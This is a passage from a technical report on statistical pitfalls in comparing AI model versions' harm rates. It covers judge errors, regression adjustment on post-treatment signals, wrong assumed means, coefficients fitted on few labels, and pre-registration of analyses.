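Fiedler recommends that a report state which estimator it used, whether the versions shared a calibration set, how large that set was, and which sources of chance error the intervals include. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, and the difference in J, all with confidence intervals. Weng and colleagues add a "Judge Card" that records the model snapshot, the audit date, the number of reruns, the rule for reading the judge's output, and the results of the policy test. The card should also include the exact policy text.

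For rare harms, the difference in J is a poor summary of how a judge's errors differ between versions. If sensitivity rises by 0.005 and specificity falls by 0.005, J stays the same, but at a 1% harm rate the measured difference between versions is still off by about half a percentage point. Audits should therefore report the difference in specificity separately, with its interval. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that specificity is unchanged unless it is also narrow, as Fiedler's mathematics questions showed.

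Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.985 with 80% power takes about 7,750 harmless responses per version, which means sampling about 7,830 responses from each if the true harm rate is 1%. People need to label only the flagged responses, because false flags can occur only among those. There would be about 140 flagged responses from the old version and 180 from the new one. Labelling every response by hand would take more labels than comparing the harm rates directly, which needs 4,670 gold labels per version.

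Once people have checked every flag, the evaluator can count only the confirmed harmful responses. False flags then no longer affect the comparison, but harmful responses that the judge missed still do. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.8 on one version and 0.7 on the other, two versions with the same true harm rate of 1% would appear to differ by 0.1 percentage points. To correct for this, people also have to label a random sample of each version's unflagged responses.

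## Derivations and simulations of bias from badly chosen adjustments

Unequal judge errors can bias a comparison based on judge scores alone. A comparison of accurate gold labels can also go wrong if the evaluator adjusts for the wrong signal, assumes the wrong mean, fits the adjustment on too little data, or chooses it after seeing the results.

### Signals that the new version has changed

Regression adjustment subtracts $\theta$ times the difference in average signal between the two versions. If the new version has changed the signal, part of that difference is real, and the adjustment subtracts that part too. Lin and Crespo give the resulting bias as

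$$-\theta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{old}}]\big)$$

Suppose the harm rate falls from 1.0% to 0.5%, and the evaluator adjusts the gold labels using a judge's score of each response. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 on both versions, so its J is 0.79 and its flag rate falls by 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395 percentage points. If the evaluator uses a coefficient of 0.445, the best weight for the old version, the adjustment removes 0.445 × 0.395, or about 0.18 points, of the real fall. The evaluator then measures a fall of about 0.32 points instead of 0.5.

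The share of the difference that disappears is $\theta J$. For a yes-or-no judge with the best weight, this equals $\rho^2$, the share of variance that the adjustment removes. A better judge therefore removes more of the difference, and a perfect one would remove all of it. The standard error shrinks by a smaller proportion than the difference does, so the test also loses power. With 4,670 responses per version, the standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.15 points, but power drops from 80% to about 58%.

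PPI can use the same scores safely because it compares labelled and unlabelled responses from the same version, so a change in the flag rate cancels out.

Adjusting for response length causes the same problem. Suppose the harm rate rises by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, and the new version's responses are 150 words longer on average. Adjusting for length subtracts 0.3 points from the new version's harm rate. But if the longer responses are more harmful because they contain more detail, those 0.3 points are harm that users would be exposed to. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that adjusting for a variable through which a treatment acts leaves only the treatment's effects that don't act through that variable. The adjusted figure therefore estimates how the versions would compare if their responses were equally long, not which version is safer.

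Adjusting for a signal that the version change affects can also make two equally safe versions look different. Suppose two versions receive the same 1,000 prompts and give harmful responses to the same nine. The old version refuses 100 harmless prompts that the new one answers. Among answered prompts, the harm rate falls from 1.0% (9 of 900) to 0.9% (9 of 1,000), although the new version is no safer on any prompt.

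*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives the example of an aggressive treatment that prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on any patient's risk of a heart attack. If researchers compare only patients with kidney failure, the treatment still appears to affect heart attacks because it changed which patients are in that group. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) splits the bias in linear models into one term for the real effect that the adjustment blocks and another for bias that arises in other ways.

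### When data gathered during a test are safe

In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Ding shows that comparing units with the same value of a signal measured after treatment generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves that signal unchanged.

Lin and Crespo's weaker condition of equal averages is enough only for a linear adjustment. A nonlinear adjustment generally requires the whole distribution to match. For example, if the new version writes more very short and very long responses but the average length stays the same, a linear adjustment for length is unbiased, but adjusting for whether a response exceeds 500 words would be biased.

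Their check did not quite test this condition. They screened Etsy's signals with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, but the bias depends on averages. Most of the signals' values were zero, so a few very large values could shift the average with little effect on the ranks.

They also suggest equivalence testing, in which the evaluator sets the largest acceptable change in advance and uses the signal only if the data rule out a larger one. This is demanding when the safety difference is small, and PPI is a much easier way to use the scores. To keep the bias below 0.05 points with a coefficient of 0.445, the evaluator has to show that the flag rate changed by less than 0.11 points. Even if the rate has not changed at all, the evaluator needs about 240,000 scored responses per version for an 80% chance of showing this.

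Companies sometimes accept a small bias to get much less noise. Deng and colleagues did this in 25 tests of search rankings at Airbnb. They separated out the bookings that would probably have happened under either ranking. These bookings had about five times the noise variance of the rest, while their true effects varied less than a seventh as much. Leaving them out raised the number of significant results from 4 to 8.

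Omitting some bookings can make a result more statistically significant but less accurate. Deng and colleagues' estimates imply that a gain in the remaining bookings usually came with a loss about a fifth as large in the omitted ones, so the omission would tend to exaggerate the total effect by about a quarter. This may be acceptable for choosing which rankings to test further, but a developer who must report the size of a safety difference should avoid it.

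### A wrong assumed mean

A control variate corrects the sample towards the signal's population mean. If the true mean is $\mu$ but the evaluator assumes $\mu_0$, the estimated rate is off by

$$-\theta(\mu-\mu_0)$$

Suppose a judge flagged 2.0% of a version's responses last month but now flags 2.5% because the judge's provider has updated it. The evaluator collects gold labels for a random sample of this month's responses and assumes the flag rate is still 2.0%. The sample is representative, but it seems to contain too many flagged responses, so an adjustment with a coefficient of 0.445 wrongly lowers the estimated harm rate by about 0.22 percentage points.

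Collecting more gold labels does not remove this error, and it makes the confidence interval more misleading. If the true harm rate is 1%, a 95% interval would contain it only about 60% of the time with 4,670 labels, and almost never with 46,700.

In a comparison, the assumed mean can cancel. If the evaluator uses the same mean and coefficient for both versions, the difference is

$$\big[\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\theta(\bar X_{\text{new}}-\mu_0)\big]-\big[\bar Y_{\text{old}}-\theta(\bar X_{\text{old}}-\mu_0)\big]=(\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\bar Y_{\text{old}})-\theta(\bar X_{\text{new}}-\bar X_{\text{old}})$$

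and $\mu_0$ has dropped out. Whether the result is unbiased then depends on the signal. A topic label on two random halves of the same week's prompts is safe. If both versions answer identical prompts, the topic averages are identical too, so the adjustment vanishes along with any benefit. A judge's score of each version's own responses would still remove part of the real difference, as before.

The error does not cancel if the evaluator tested the versions in different rounds. Suppose the old version's estimate dates from last month, when the flag rate really was 2.0%, and the new version's estimate, made this month, still uses that figure. Only the new version's estimate is 0.22 points too low, so an identical model would appear to have improved by that much. Using HERO's historical mean carries a similar risk.

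The error also doesn't fully cancel when the two versions use different coefficients. Coefficients of 0.445 for the old version and 0.3 for the new one leave an error of about 0.07 points. According to *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (2025), Booking and Netflix use one coefficient for both groups, while Meta and Microsoft use separate ones. Either is fine in an ordinary A/B test, where the mean comes from the test's own users, but a shared coefficient is safer when the mean comes from outside the test.

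A mean from stored data also contains chance error, even if nothing has changed since. *A Control Variate Approach for Improving Efficiency of Ensemble Monte Carlo* (2008) shows that this error shrinks only as the database grows, in proportion to one over the square root of its size. With 20,000 stored scores and a flag rate of 2.0%, it adds a standard error of about 0.04 points to the estimated harm rate. If a developer reuses the database for every release, the same error enters every estimate.

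The remedy is to estimate the mean from a fresh sample of the population under test, using the current judge. *Exploiting Correlated Auxiliary Feedback in Parameterized Bandits* (2023) notes that the result stays unbiased if the estimated mean is unbiased. At a flag rate of 2.5%, about 19,000 fresh scores would reduce the standard error from this source to 0.05 points.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took this approach with self-driving cars and walking robots in *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*. They combined a few expensive tests with many cheap simulations, and used the extra simulations to estimate the signal's mean. Their proof assumes that the extra scenarios come from the same population as the expensive tests. Because the scenarios can come from human drivers or from tests of other systems, an engineer would need to check this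 assumption, just as an AI developer should check that stored prompts still resemble current traffic.

### Coefficients fitted on few harmful responses

An evaluator who fits $\theta$ on the same labels used for the estimate introduces a bias that disappears in large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, derive its exact size for tuned PPI with unlimited judge scores. For a judge that flags a share $p$ of responses, their formula simplifies to

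$$-\frac{\theta(1-2p)}{n}$$

The bias arises because the coefficient and the correction depend on the same responses. A sample with unusually many flagged harmful responses produces a large coefficient and a large downward correction, but a sample with no harmful responses produces a coefficient of zero and no upward correction. The estimated harm rate is therefore too low on average.

For the judge in the example, the bias is about −0.43 points with 100 gold labels, which would make a true harm rate of 1% look like 0.57% on average. It shrinks to 0.04 points with 1,000 labels and to less than 0.01 with 4,670.

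The usual standard error is also too small, because it treats the fitted coefficient as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that this standard error is always smaller than the one from gold labels alone, even if the judge's scores are random. In their experiment with protein data, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the gold labels. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

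Cross-fitting removes the bias. The evaluator splits the labelled responses at random into two halves, adjusts each half's estimate with the coefficient estimated from the other half, and averages the two results.

Each coefficient is then independent of the responses it adjusts. But it is still noisy, and with few labels the noise can outweigh the benefit of the judge. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that cross-fitted PPI beats gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.59, so ten labels would be enough.

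Rare harms need far more. Applying Mani and colleagues' general formula to the same judge at a 1% harm rate gives:

| Gold labels | Expected harmful responses | Change in variance from using the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | +27% |
| 350 | 3.5 | about 0% |
| 500 | 5 | −10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | −23% |
| 3,000 | 30 | −31% |
| Unlimited | – | −35% |

A coefficient from earlier labelled data avoids both the bias and most of this cost.

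Fitting a prediction model on the same labels is riskier than fitting one coefficient, because a flexible model can overfit. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated this with 500 items, 50 of them labeled. The 95% intervals contained the true mean 58% of the time in one design and 42% in another. Cross-fitting raised these figures to 92% and 91%. Intervals based on a crude prediction rule fixed in advance contained the true mean about 95% of the time in both designs, but they were wider than intervals from the labels alone.

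With 50 labels in Lee and Kim's second design, the typical error of the cross-fitted estimate was 0.51, compared with 0.23 for a simple average of the labels. This contradicts their conclusion that cross-fitting outperformed labels alone in every scenario. Cross-fitting had made the intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but the model was still too poor to be useful.

Other methods have similar trouble with few labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a flexible correction of the judge's scores with 20 yes-or-no labels, and the resulting intervals covered the true value 81% to 87% of the time. Fitting the correction for each item without that item's label raised coverage to between 90.5% and 92.5% but increased the estimate's error. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which items to label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset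 of rare events.

Even unadjusted confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals for the difference between two models were also too narrow, whether or not the models answered the same questions.

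Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the standard confidence interval formula with fewer than a few hundred items, but the minimum should be higher for rare harms. At a harm rate of 1%, the standard 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time with 100 responses and 80% with 300. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, contains it about 92% and 97% of the time.

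They recommend a Bayesian calculation for the difference between two versions. The evaluator draws many plausible harm rates for each version from a beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Their default assumption, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless response to each version's results. The addition matters little for common outcomes, but it doubles the number of harmful responses if the test found only one.

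### Adjustments chosen after seeing the results

An evaluator can also produce a false difference by trying several valid adjustments and reporting the most striking result. Suppose two versions are equally harmful, and the evaluator has ten unrelated signals that each explain 5% of the variance. Adjusting for one signal at a time and reporting any significant result gives a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of 5%. The rate stays this low because all ten analyses start from the same raw difference.

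Searching through strata is worse, because the results in different strata are independent. With $k$ strata and no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1-0.95^k$$

which is 40% for ten prompt categories and 64% for twenty. A larger sample does not lower these rates, since each test still has a 5% false alarm rate.

Choosing signals by checking the current test for imbalance can lead an evaluator to drop useful ones. If the new version happened to receive more weapons prompts, the evaluator might drop the weapons category because it is unbalanced, even though adjusting for it is most useful in that case. Lin and Crespo recommend using past experiments to choose among signals that the version might affect. They measured their method's gains on the same 29 experiments they had used to choose the signals, so new experiments would be a fairer test.

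The best protection is to settle the analysis before anyone sees the results. A written plan should name the prompts, the scoring rule, the signals, the source of each coefficient and mean, the strata and their weights, and the main statistical test. The evaluator can explore other analyses afterwards but should report them separately. If it is too late to choose the signals in advance, the evaluator can hide which version produced each response and choose the signals that best predict harm overall, so that the choice cannot favour either version.

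The evaluator can test the plan by running the same version twice and treating the second run as a new version. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such comparisons should be significant. An 80% chance of detecting a false alarm rate of 10% requires about 185 independent comparisons. Each comparison has to repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of signals, or the test will miss the false alarms that this choice creates. Running the same version in two months can also reveal an outdated mean.

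A same-version test cannot show whether an adjustment shrinks the estimate of a real difference, because the two runs have no real difference between them. The evaluator should therefore also try the method on a known difference, for example by replacing a known share of one run's harmless responses with harmful ones. In the judge-score example, the adjusted estimate would recover only about two thirds of that difference.

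### Which errors cause bias

| Choice | Effect on the estimate | Does a larger sample fix it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal or poor coefficient, fixed in advance, with the right mean | Less precise | It offsets the lost precision | Use better historical data |
| Inaccurate judge in PPI, with random gold labels from each version | Less precise | It offsets the lost precision | Improve the judge or lower its weight |
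| Poorly chosen strata with the right weights | Less precise | It offsets the lost precision | Use proportional allocation |
| Wrong stratum weights | Biased | No | Estimate the weights from current traffic |
| Signal that the version changed | Biased | No | Use prompt signals or PPI |
| Wrong assumed mean | Biased, unless it cancels between versions | No | Measure the mean again |
| Coefficient or model fitted on few labels | Slightly biased, with intervals that are too narrow | Yes | Use cross-fitting or earlier data |
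| Adjustment chosen for its result | Biased, with too many false alarms | No | Fix the analysis in advance |
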